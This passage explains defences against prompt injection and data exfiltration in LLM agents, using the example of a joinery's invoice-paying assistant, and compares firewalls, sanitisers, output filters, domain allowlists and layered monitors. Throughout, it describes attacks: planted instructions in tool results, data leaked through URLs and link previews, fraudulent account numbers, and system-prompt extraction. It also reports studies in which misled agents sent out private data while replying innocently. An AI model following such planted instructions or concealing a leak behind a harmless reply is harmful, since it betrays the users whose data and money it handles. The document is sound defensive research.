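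The data firewall remains, and its rules are still learned from pairs of conversations. It turns a street address into "London region" and a medical appointment into a day when the user is unavailable. Its only inputs are the user's records and the rules, so the travel agent cannot try to persuade it. But it treats each item separately, so someone who learns a region, a family's make-up and a rare allergy may still be able to identify the user.

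Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the revised design with 864 attacks in travel planning, insurance and property. A language model judged whether each attack had worked:

| Assistant | Privacy attacks that succeeded, without and with firewalls | Security attacks that succeeded, without and with | Parts of the task covered during privacy attacks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9%, 16.8% | 10.7%, 4.2% | 96.3%, 99.2% |
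| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9%, 10.2% | 23.9%, 1.0% | 82.8%, 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | 84.7%, 10.2% | 60.4%, 3.4% | 96.6%, 91.5% |

Two of the three assistants covered more of the task with the firewalls than without them, while the third, GPT-5, covered 5 points less. The attacking agent responds to the conversation but gives up on an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

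Abdelnabi and colleagues derived the rules from two of the four invented users, but the rules also worked for the other two. In travel planning with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time against the first two users and 9.1% against the others. When the researchers used only a half or a quarter of the examples, at most one in 12 attacks of either kind succeeded, though the test was small.

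They then reviewed the remaining failures by hand. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant gave more detail than necessary, such as mentioning rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None came from an attacker defeating the code. About three-quarters of the security failures were offers of genuine products the user did not need. These passed because an unnecessary insurance add-on has the same fields as a necessary one.

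### A false account number in a valid field

The same weakness is more serious for the joinery. The fraudulent invoice in the timber merchant's name passes the sanitiser because the merchant is in the register, the amount and date are plausible, and the attacker's account number has eight digits. The assistant then prepares the payment.

The payment rule has to stop it, because the schema can establish only that the value looks like an account number.

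Both groups of designers accept this limit. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, but a planted entry supplies the wrong email address. The agent calls the right tool, so neither of their modules has anything to remove. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false data from the attacks they defend against. They concede that their firewall may make it more dangerous, because a made-up offer without the sales talk gives the assistant fewer reasons for suspicion. The joinery's owner might have noticed odd wording in the fraudster's email, but once the email is reduced to six fields, the fraud looks like every other invoice.

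Abdelnabi and colleagues regard false data as ordinary fraud, which markets already handle through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. They suggest comparing values with a trusted source where one exists. For account numbers, that source is the joinery's register, and the payment rule already checks against it. The firm could also run this check in the sanitiser, but there it would miss an account number that the owner pasted into the chat.

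If the payment tool took the account number from the register, the schema would not need an account field, but nobody would notice when the merchant really did change banks. Keeping the field lets the code detect when the two numbers differ and prompt a telephone call.

Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a planted entry falsifies the total. The tool and the recipient are correct, but no register contains the correct amount. To catch a false amount, the joinery would need a delivery record, as it would for timber that never arrived.

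Yu and colleagues point out that AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger a tool call the user did not want. A near-zero attack success rate on it therefore does not show that an agent is safe against false values. Two newer benchmarks address this gap. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) tests whether an agent has valid evidence for the critical values in its tool calls, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it.

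### Whether tailoring is worth the trouble

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built the Sanitizer to work anywhere without tuning, and they present this as an advantage over the Abdelnabi firewalls, which need policies for each task. They also criticise PromptArmor for using a different prompt on each benchmark, which they think limits how well it generalises. Their position will appeal to anyone who runs an agent with hundreds of tools, because somebody would otherwise have to write and maintain hundreds of schemas.

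The criticism of PromptArmor does not apply to schemas, though. A detection prompt written for one benchmark may catch that benchmark's attacks and miss others. A schema describes legitimate data rather than attacks, so its weakness is unfamiliar legitimate data, such as a new kind of invoice.

In the first version of their paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues call sanitising the input of something like a search engine intractable because the text could be about anything, whereas a single task needs only a small vocabulary. Even a skilled attacker cannot use persuasion when confined to that vocabulary. The Sanitizer's failures in the harder Slack test partly support this argument.

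Nobody has published a like-for-like comparison. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test on AgentDojo, and Yu and colleagues did not test the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer, AgentSys and the combined ParseData and CheckTool all reduced attack success on AgentDojo to below 1%, so only utility could distinguish them. But their undefended agents completed from 49% to 84% of tasks, so the utility scores with a defence are not comparable either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the PromptArmor figures in their own AgentDojo comparison from its designers' published results.

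The revised Abdelnabi paper comes closest to a direct test. The researchers adapted AirGapAgent, an earlier defence that needs no learned rules. A model considers whether each item of the user's data is relevant to the task, then releases it in full or withholds it. On the same travel attacks with GPT-5, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the two firewalls. Some of that difference may come from the Language Converter and not from the tailored data rules, because AirGapAgent had nothing to filter the travel agent's messages. The comparison also relies on the researchers' own adaptation of a competing defence.

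A fair trial would test a general sanitiser and a schema on the same agent and the same tasks, against an attacker who knows each defence and gets the same number of attempts. The attacks would have to include false values as well as planted instructions, and some tasks would have to depend on free text, where a schema should do worst. The trial should also count the hours people spend writing and repairing the schema, since avoiding that work is the main attraction of a general sanitiser.

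Until someone runs that trial, the choice depends mostly on the data. The joinery receives one kind of document, and a schema with six fields covers nearly all of it. The code limits what a misled model can pass on, so that limit does not depend on any benchmark. Nobody could write such a schema for an assistant that reads whatever web pages its owner needs.

### New tools, changed formats and free text

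A schema goes out of date when the business changes. If the joinery starts buying hinges from an Irish supplier that bills in euros, the code will drop the currency because the schema allows only GBP. If the assistant then treats the amount as pounds, the joinery overpays. The Language Converter drops invalid fields and carries on, which suits a conversation where the assistant can ask again. For invoices, the code should hold any record with a missing field and show the owner the original email.

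Each new tool needs its own schema. Suppose the firm gives the assistant access to delivery records, and drivers can type comments into them. Until someone writes a schema for that tool, the system must either withhold its results from the model or pass them on with the comments included. The second option reopens the route that the invoice schema closed.

ParseData avoids this work. The model writes a specification for each call, so a new tool or a changed format needs no human attention, but the firm gives up the fixed rules that code can enforce.

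Abdelnabi and colleagues' method falls between the two. If the schema blocks legitimate messages, the developer adds examples of honest conversations and has the model extend it. If it lets too much through, the developer removes fields or narrows their values. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave automatic maintenance to future work and expect people to review the rules, much as network administrators do with ordinary firewalls. The examples can come from sources such as a supervised trial or old customer service transcripts, but these record what people did, which may differ from what they would approve of. If the joinery's bookkeeper used to send suppliers more information than they needed, rules learned from those emails would permit it. The developer also has to learn new rules for each type of business, because a travel agent may need information that an estate agent doesn't. In their tests,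 the rules let allergy information through for travel but not for property.

Free text is the hardest case. The timber merchant may write that two beams were missing from the delivery and that the firm should wait for a corrected invoice. The owner needs to know this, but none of the existing fields can hold it. A "comments" field would let the remark through, along with anything an attacker wrote there.

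One solution is to treat the comment like the hotel name. The assistant receives a label, "note_1", which it can forward to the owner. Code replaces the label with the comment's text when it delivers the message, so the owner can read about the missing beams without the assistant ever seeing the text. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same technique in systems that keep untrusted content away from the model with permissions to act.

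This works when a person makes the decision, but a coding agent has to read error messages and documentation itself and revise its plan as it goes. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect that most fields in such work would be free text and that replacing them with labels would become the main defence, which might make the agent less useful. They consider it an open question which tasks suit a schema.

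## Checking what the agent sends out

A sanitiser on incoming text will sometimes miss a planted sentence, and the model may then follow it. The joinery comes to harm only when the assistant makes a payment, sends an email or requests a web page, so a check on those actions can still prevent it.

A check that reads only the agent's reply to the user would miss most data leaks of the kind shown in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). In that study, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B summarised web pages controlled by an attacker, who did not need to know the agent's prompt or model. The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those cases its reply to the user looked harmless.

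The set-up favoured the attacker, because the private data was in plain view and the agent had almost no standing instructions. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to current products. But any agent can leak data through a tool call and then write an innocent-looking reply, so the check has to cover tool calls.

Some read-only tools also send data outside the firm. A web search passes the search terms to an outside company, but a look-up in the joinery's own register stays inside the firm.

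### The Minimizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues pair their Sanitizer with the Minimizer, a language model that filters outgoing tool calls. Before the tool receives the agent's arguments, the Minimizer reads them along with the user's request and a description of the tool, and removes any confidential information the tool does not need. The Minimizer never reads the tool results, so an attacker's words reach it only if the agent copies them into an argument.

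On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Minimizer alone cut attack success from 57.69% to 18.15%. It also cut benign utility from 83.02% to 70.01% and more than doubled the time the user tasks took.

Most of the attacks the Minimizer stopped were attempts to steal data. If a planted sentence makes the joinery's assistant email the supplier list to a stranger, the Minimizer can delete the list, because paying invoices doesn't require sending it to anyone. The stranger then receives an email without it. But the Minimizer only edits a call's arguments and doesn't decide whether the call should happen, so it can't stop a planted sentence that makes the assistant pay £2,400 into the attacker's account. That call contains a name, an account number and an amount, and the Minimizer can't delete any of them because every payment needs all three.

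The results for AgentDojo's individual suites, measured with a different standard attack, fit this explanation. Attack success fell by three-quarters on Slack tasks, from 60.6% to 14.9%, but only by two-fifths on banking tasks, from 37.7% to 22.5%. The suites differ in other ways, and some banking attacks also steal data, so this is only rough support.

The Minimizer can also replace correct arguments with invented ones. In one travel task without an attack, the user wanted hotels in Paris and London, and the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels it had found. The Minimizer, which had not seen the search results, replaced the hotels' names with those of four famous hotels, including the Ritz in Paris. In another call, it reduced four hotel names to "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel".

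An invented account number would be much worse for the joinery. Code could prevent this by accepting the Minimizer's version only if every value in it also appears in the original call. The model could then remove information but not add any, much as Progent lets a policy shrink freely but not grow.

### Giving the agent less to leak

The Minimizer acts after the agent has seen the private data. It is safer to give the agent only the data its task requires. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, distinguishes between defences that hide data from the model and those that only label it. Labelled data is still in the prompt, so a misled model can still send it.

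Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built an early system on this principle. Their agent answers questions from a third party, such as a restaurant or a doctor's office, on a user's behalf. It works in three steps:

1. The user describes the task. A first model goes through the user's data and selects the items the task requires, before any contact with the third party.
2. A second model talks to the third party and has access only to those items.
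3. If the third party asks for something else, the system can refer the request to the user, who decides whether to release it.

The third party cannot influence the selection because nothing it writes reaches the first model. Even if it completely misleads the second model, it can obtain only the selected items.

The researchers tested this with invented user profiles. The attacker knew the agent's design and what kinds of data it held, and could ask one question. They measured how much private data the agent withheld and how much relevant data it shared. The baseline agent had access to the whole profile:

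| Model and design | Private data withheld, without and with an attack | Relevant data shared, without and with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, baseline | 94.4%, 45.2% | 98.9%, 98.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2%, 96.7% | 88.7%, 87.3% |
| GPT-4, baseline | 93.8%, 31.4% | 79.6%, 100.0% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0%, 86.8% | 78.9%, 88.9% |

The baseline agents protected private data well until someone tried to mislead them. With Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent protected data almost as well under attack as without one, but it withheld about one in nine relevant items.

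These figures come from multiple-choice questions on the easier part of the test. On the full test with open-ended questions, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra withheld 84.2% of private data under attack, compared with 31.3% for the baseline. Gemini Ultra also labelled which data was private, which may have favoured it, although people checked the labels. One label marked holiday preferences as acceptable for an agent to share when arranging a job interview.

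The selection depends on a clear description of the task. When the first model was given only the general area, such as "recommendations", the share of private data withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, while for doctor's appointments it stayed at 100%. Selected items can also reveal other private data, since an email address often contains its owner's name.

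All of these models are now old, and each test was a single question and answer. Bagdasarian later worked on Conseca and on the Abdelnabi firewalls, which extend the idea to longer conversations and let through far fewer privacy attacks than an adapted AirGapAgent.

The joinery can apply the principle without a model. If the register tool returns one supplier's record at a time, and only for suppliers with an unpaid invoice, most of the supplier list never enters the prompt.

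### Matching known secrets

An exact-match filter is a deterministic check that searches each outgoing message for secrets on a list supplied by the developer, such as passwords and account numbers. If it finds one, it blocks the message or masks the secret.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* why checking outgoing messages is easier than recognising attacks. There are endless ways to ask a model for a password, so no list of suspicious phrases is complete, but the firm knows its own passwords and can search for them. If the joinery has 60 suppliers, the filter searches each email for their 60 account numbers, regardless of what misled the model.

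The filter recognises only the forms on its list, so it will miss an account number that the model has written out in words or otherwise transformed. Removing spaces and hyphens before the comparison catches the usual ways of laying out a number, but nobody can list every transformation. Reworded information is even harder to catch. If the joinery wants to keep a supplier's discount secret, a filter for "12%" will miss "about an eighth off".

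Deep and colleagues tested such a filter as one of nine configurations, but they scored leaks by the same kind of matching, so their scores don't measure how often reworded secrets got through. To catch these, they suggest adding a second, model-based check that whoever is talking to the agent can't reach. This is difficult to arrange because the check has to read text that an attacker may have influenced.

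Short secrets cause false alarms. Suppose an email full of dates and invoice numbers contains 100 different runs of four digits. If the digits were random, the email would have about a 1% chance of containing a particular four-digit PIN. With 100 different runs of eight digits, the chance of it containing a particular eight-digit account number would be about one in a million.

The list also has to vary with the route, because a payment call needs an account number, which has no place in most emails. *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises developers to check everything an agent sends to users, other agents, memory and logs, and to mask or block data depending on its type. A filter on the joinery's emails would not stop the assistant from writing a password into a log that an outside contractor can read.

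Some secrets don't need to reach the model. The payment tool can hold the joinery's bank credential and use it without putting it in the prompt. The assistant then can't disclose the credential in any form, so this protects it better than any filter would.

### Links and destinations

Another way to stop a leak is to control where data can go, whatever the data is. Lan and colleagues compared several defences, with 30 runs of the same attack for each:

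| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 30 |
| A rule in the prompt against following web text | 20 |
| The rule and the labels | 17 |
| A filter for words such as "password" in web addresses | 0 |
| A list of permitted domains | 0 |

In all 30 runs, the agent tried to send the data to the attacker's domain, and code blocked each request because that domain was not on the list of permitted domains.

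The word filter's result of zero leaks is less convincing. It blocked a request in only seven runs, and in the other 23 the agent apparently didn't try to leak data, although it had leaked data every time without a defence. A filter that examines finished requests should not change what the model attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the data, but then the data should have passed the filter and reached the attacker.

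A list of permitted domains also has limits, because an attacker may gain control of a page on a permitted site, or a permitted site may redirect requests elsewhere. A filter that inspects each request separately can also miss data spread across several. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another and tracking where the data came from, as CaMeL does.

A general assistant has to open pages that nobody could list in advance. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that requesting a page sends the website the page's full address, which websites commonly log. A misled agent can therefore leak private data just by opening an address that contains it.

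OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's method, the agent can open a page automatically if its address is already in a web index that OpenAI keeps separate from users' conversations. An address newly built from a user's private data is unlikely to be in that index. If the address is not there, the agent avoids opening the page automatically, and the user may see a warning that the address could include information from the conversation. OpenAI calls the system Safe Url and also applies it to searches by its Deep Research agent.

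The rule does not establish that a page is trustworthy, since a public page can still contain a planted instruction. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that small leaks remain possible, and proposes stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. It also warns that the rule protects only the products whose developers adopt it. Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool with the same risk in mind, but Willison reported in 2026 that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

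Sometimes a program other than the agent makes the request that leaks data. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how chat systems such as Slack fetch any link in a message to show a preview. A link that contains private data can therefore leak it before anyone clicks. Developers can turn off previews for messages their app posts to Slack.

This exposes a gap in the joinery's policy, which lets the assistant write to the owner without approval. If the owner's program loads links or images automatically, a message addressed only to the owner could still send data to an attacker. The output sanitiser should remove links and images from these messages, since a summary of payments needs neither.

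### What may leave the joinery

The timber merchant has sent invoice 1187 for £2,400. The assistant has to pay it and then email the merchant to confirm. The two actions need different information:

| Information | Email to the merchant | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number, amount and payment date | Keep | Keep |
| Merchant's account number | Remove | Keep, so that code can compare it with the register |
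| Other suppliers' details | Remove | Remove |
| Links | Remove | Remove |
| Other free text | Keep only if the owner approves it | Remove |

Code can enforce nearly all of this. It can write the confirmation from a template with fields for only an invoice number, an amount and a date, which leaves no field for the supplier list. The template omits the account number because the email may be going to a fraudster posing as the merchant, and the real merchant already knows the number.

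Free text in the payment tool needs the same care, because bank transfers usually include a reference that the recipient can read. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' examples from AgentDojo, an undefended agent sent an attacker one cent with another person's account number in the reference. The joinery's code should write the reference itself, using only the invoice number.

A filter that removes too much can interfere with the task and with other defences. If the Minimizer deletes the invoice number from the confirmation, the merchant may have to ask which invoice it refers to. If it deletes the number from the payment call, the merchant receives £2,400 without a reference and may send a reminder. The code that prevents duplicate payments identifies them by invoice number, so it has no record that the firm has paid invoice 1187, and the assistant may pay again.

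The payment rule should therefore run last, on the exact call that will go to the bank, and refuse any call with a missing field. After a refusal, the invoice stays unpaid until the assistant tries again or the owner steps in, which is inconvenient but cheaper than paying twice. Frequent refusals are also a risk, since AWS warns that overly broad filters push teams to weaken or disable them.

### Choosing between code and a model

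An agent should not have access to data its task does not need. When the task does need the data, the choice of check depends on whether someone can define that data in advance. Code is well suited to checking passwords, account numbers, card numbers and permitted destinations, because a person can list the values or describe their format.

A model is suited to filtering data whose sensitivity depends on who receives it and why. The joinery may discuss late deliveries with the merchant responsible but not with that merchant's competitor, and a list of forbidden words can't express that rule. The model will sometimes be wrong, so code should restrict it to deleting information, and the owner should approve any message where a mistake would be serious.

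## Combining the layers

The joinery can now check an email before the assistant reads it, a payment before it reaches the bank, and a message before it leaves the firm. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that nuclear plants work on the same principle, backing up equipment that is already reliable with monitoring and emergency plans. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without working out what each one is worth.

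### When layers multiply

An attack gets through a set of checks only if every check misses it. If the checks fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates:

P(all miss) = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through. Most real combinations fall between these two rates.

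Checks with quite different designs can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose nine in ten attacks are easy, and each check misses 2% of them. The rest are hard, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check still misses 10% overall, but the three together miss

0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 5.5%

That is 55 times the 0.1% that simple multiplication predicts, although nothing connects the checks except the difficulty of the attacks.

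The multiplication also assumes that every check examines every action. If the first check can approve an action by itself, the later checks never run on it and can't correct a wrong approval.

### Why similar checks miss the same attacks

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers worked separately from the same specification, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and argues that this applies even more to language models. It cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models were independent.

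Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for checks on agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a good check should block. One layer consisted of 174 rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict. Here are two of the pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
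|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude model | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) ÷ ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. Two independent checks give n = 2. The two Claude models give n of about 1.3, so the second model adds about a third of a layer. Combining the rules with the model gives n of about 2.1.

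Using models from different companies made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together were worth 1.26 layers when Yang counted only outright blocks as catches. By the same count, adding the rules to a set of three models caught 86 more actions, while adding a fourth model caught 22. (Both numbers are totals over the four possible sets of three.)

Improving one layer does not always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that a set of three models had missed.

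Part of the overlap between models comes from cases that are hard for any model. Yang estimates that part at 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The data do not establish what causes the rest.

A mixed pair of defences does better because each uses different evidence. Three language models could all accept the fraudulent invoice in the timber merchant's name, because nothing in the email shows that the account number is wrong. The joinery's payment rule checks the number against the register, which none of the models was given.

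Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and any model, but formal tests did not establish independence. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them on most of the test cases. On 87 cases not used for this, the rules missed 53%. On another research team's set of risky commands, the rules and the models overlapped much more, though still less than the models did with one another. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

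### What false alarms cost

Misses multiply because every check has to fail. False alarms add up, because a single one is enough to interrupt a task. If an agent makes N tool calls, and k independent checks examine each call with a false alarm rate of f, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^(N × k)

Consider a legitimate task with 20 tool calls, three checks on each call and a false alarm rate of 0.5% per check. If false alarms are independent, the chance that the task is stopped at least once is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. To bring this down to 5%, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 1,200 calls.

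More tasks stop when the checks raise false alarms independently. If all three checks always raised false alarms on the same calls, only about 10% of tasks would stop. A firm that mixes different kinds of check to catch more attacks should therefore expect more interruptions too.

The joinery could check only the calls that matter. If two of the 20 calls are payments or emails and the rest are look-ups, three checks on those two would interrupt about 3% of tasks. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach, which is to find out first where attacks do damage and put the defences there. They warn that a defence at every interface is costly and fragile and can slow the system down. They tested a research assistant made by the chip company NVIDIA, where several of them work.

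Another option is to stop a call only when at least two of the three checks flag it. With the rates used above, this would interrupt about 0.15% of 20-call tasks, but attacks would get through 2.8% of the time instead of 0.1%. That might be acceptable for a draft that the owner will read anyway, but a bank transfer should be stopped if any check flags it.

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% may also be optimistic for a language model. In one of Yang's test runs, a model recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions (1.6%). In another run under different conditions, the same recorded version raised 76 (20%). Some of the harmless cases were deliberately hard, so everyday rates should be lower, but a firm would have to measure them on its own system.

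The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence does after raising it. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence that can remove an injected request and let the agent continue with the real one. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.67% of its tasks when the defence could do this, but only 13.33% when it could only block.

Some checks refer doubtful actions to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of Yang's 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't, so its value as a layer depends on whether someone reads the referrals carefully.

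### The Swept AI study

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues, from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, published one of the longest tests of layered defences. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's standing instructions. An attacking model, which had not been given the secrets, tried to extract them through the chat window. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, using the results of each round to improve its next attempts. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

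Each response received a score from 0 to 1. A complete secret added 0.30, the chatbot's name 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words from the instructions 0.05. Any score above zero counted as a leak. A defence counted as broken once a response scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

| Configuration | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Input filter (text patterns and a model-based classifier) | 39 |
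| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Held for 500 rounds |
| All defences together | Held for 500 rounds |
| All defences except the output filter | Did not break in 5,000 attacks, but leaked 23 times |

The output filter blocks any response that contains pieces of the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

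Deep and colleagues conclude that only a check in ordinary code can be trusted, but the filter's score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The scorer and the filter both look for exact text, so the filter removes almost everything the scorer could count. They concede that both miss a reworded secret. The attacker also had little to learn from, because every attempt against the filter scored zero.

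The result without the output filter is more informative about layering. The worst of the 23 leaks scored 0.10, below the 0.30 for a single secret, so the leaks could have contained the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions, but no complete secret in its original form. Each of the other five defences broke within 277 rounds when used alone, but together they kept the secrets through 500 rounds. All five depended at least partly on the same model, so layers with much in common can still be worth combining. However, the comparison seems to rest on one long run per configuration, and another run might turn out differently.

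The three secrets also leaked from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models had only their built-in safety settings. Gemini and GPT-5.4 reached their highest scores in 10 rounds, and Claude in 300. Each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could reflect a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender.

Swept AI sells security testing, and the paper recommends that firms verify their defences with tools like the company's. The task was to keep secrets in a chat where the attacker typed directly to the model, and the study did not test agents that act. An exact-match filter suits that task but would not stop a £2,400 payment to the wrong account. The study also did not measure how many legitimate answers the defences blocked.

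### The Sanitizer and the Minimizer together

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did test a combination on agents. They ran AgentDojo's tasks with GPT-4o and with both of their filters, the Sanitizer on tool results and the Minimizer on outgoing tool calls:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
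| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer had already stopped every attack, so adding the Minimizer could not improve security. It lowered the agent's benign utility by almost 16 percentage points. The drop would be about 9 points if measured from the lower benign utility of 67.68% that the paper's detailed results give for the Sanitizer.

When the two defences are combined, the shares of benign utility that each keeps seem to multiply, much as miss rates do in theory. The Minimizer alone kept 84% of the undefended agent's benign utility. Multiplying the Sanitizer's result by that share predicts 62% for the pair, or 57% with the lower figure. The measured utility was 58.41%, between the two predictions.

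Adding the Minimizer lowered benign utility by 12 points with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, but hardly changed it with two Qwen3 models. With the smaller Qwen3 model, it also slightly reduced attack success on a corrected version of AgentDojo, from 0.82% with the Sanitizer alone to 0.32% with both filters.

These results suggest leaving out the Minimizer, but they come from attacks that the Sanitizer stops easily. The Sanitizer failed in 30% of cases in the harder Slack test, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not repeat that test with both filters. The Minimizer stopped about three-quarters of the standard Slack attacks. If it stopped the same share of the attacks that got past the Sanitizer, the failure rate would fall from 30% to about 7%, which could justify some loss of utility. But it might do much worse, since both filters are language models and may miss the same attacks.

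### Taking one layer away

Researchers usually measure a layer's contribution through ablation, which means removing the layer and rerunning the test. *AgentVisor* reports the results of removing each of its three checks in turn. Removing one raised the success rate of direct injection to 38.95%, and removing another raised the success rate of indirect injection to 13.33%. The third check mattered less, with 8.89% of indirect attacks succeeding without it. Each check therefore stopped some attacks that the other two missed.

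*MutMem* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, had a different result. Without a defence, the agent retrieved planted material for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer, a signed label on each stored item, removed all of it. The second layer changed nothing in 200 comparisons, and the third never had anything to act on. As with the Minimizer, this test cannot show whether the later layers would help if the first failed.

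*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested all seven combinations of three layers. Using all three gave a false alarm rate of 4.8%, lower than the 6.9% and 7.4% for two of the pairs. Under the simple formula for false alarms, adding a layer can never lower the rate, because the formula assumes that the other layers' verdicts stay the same. That assumption did not hold in this system because the middle layer changed what reached the last one.

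The same interaction can distort an ablation. Suppose the joinery sends doubtful emails to a second model and holds any that the model does not clear. Removing that model could mean letting all the doubtful emails through or holding them all. Letting them through would make the model look essential for security, while holding them might make it look useful only for saving the owner's time.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found this problem in BARBICAN, their own group's four-stage gateway for tool calls. They tested it on 25,000 prompts, of which 7,453 were borderline and went to a classifier near the end. Switching the classifier off changed 12 to 674 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. They then left it in place but forced it to always give the same verdict, which showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with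 a much stronger classifier hardly changed the system's results, because the gateway blocked nearly all borderline prompts whatever the classifier's verdict.

They also reviewed 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating each part to measure its contribution. Only one came with a full description of what happened to the inputs the missing part would have handled. The Swept AI ablation is easier to interpret, because without the output filter the response goes straight to the user.

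Averages can also hide attacks that a layer fails to stop. Ghosh and colleagues added rules to the last stage of the NVIDIA assistant's prompts and cut the average risk score for a group of attacks by about half, but every type of attack in the group still succeeded fully at least once. They did not measure how the rules affected the assistant's usefulness.

### Google's layers for Gemini

Commercial products now combine most of the defences that researchers have tested separately. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* follows a user who asks Gemini why last month's electricity bill was $389. To answer, the agent has to read emails, log in to the supplier's website and analyse old bills. Google describes five layers, in this order:

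1. **An isolated computer.** Gemini browses and runs code in a temporary virtual machine in Google's cloud, separate from other systems.
2. **Checks for prompt injection.** Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before the planning model reads them. The model itself then looks for signs of injection. Fixed rules outside the model limit which links it can open and where it can send data.
3. **Policy Guardian.** This inspects commands, scripts and changes to files before they take effect. Rules pass routine operations quickly, and a language model compares doubtful ones with the user's request and the session so far. It can block a command, ask the user or tell the agent to try a safer way.
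4. **Action Safety Agent.** Before Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected app, this agent compares the action with the original request and the earlier steps. It asks the user to confirm actions with serious consequences, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site.
5. **User takeover.** When Gemini reaches a login page, it hands the browser to the user, so the model does not see the password. In the example this happens early on, before Gemini analyses the bills.

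The design combines code, models and human decisions, an approach Yang's results support. It also limits interruptions, because Gemini can research and draft without asking for confirmation, and the task can continue after a command fails a check.

It is unknown whether the layers fail independently. The classifiers, the planning model's own checks, Policy Guardian's judge and the Action Safety Agent all appear to rely on machine learning, and Google does not describe how much they have in common. Policy Guardian's quick route may also let a harmful command skip the language model if the rules wrongly treat it as routine. The virtual machine and the link rules could still limit the damage.

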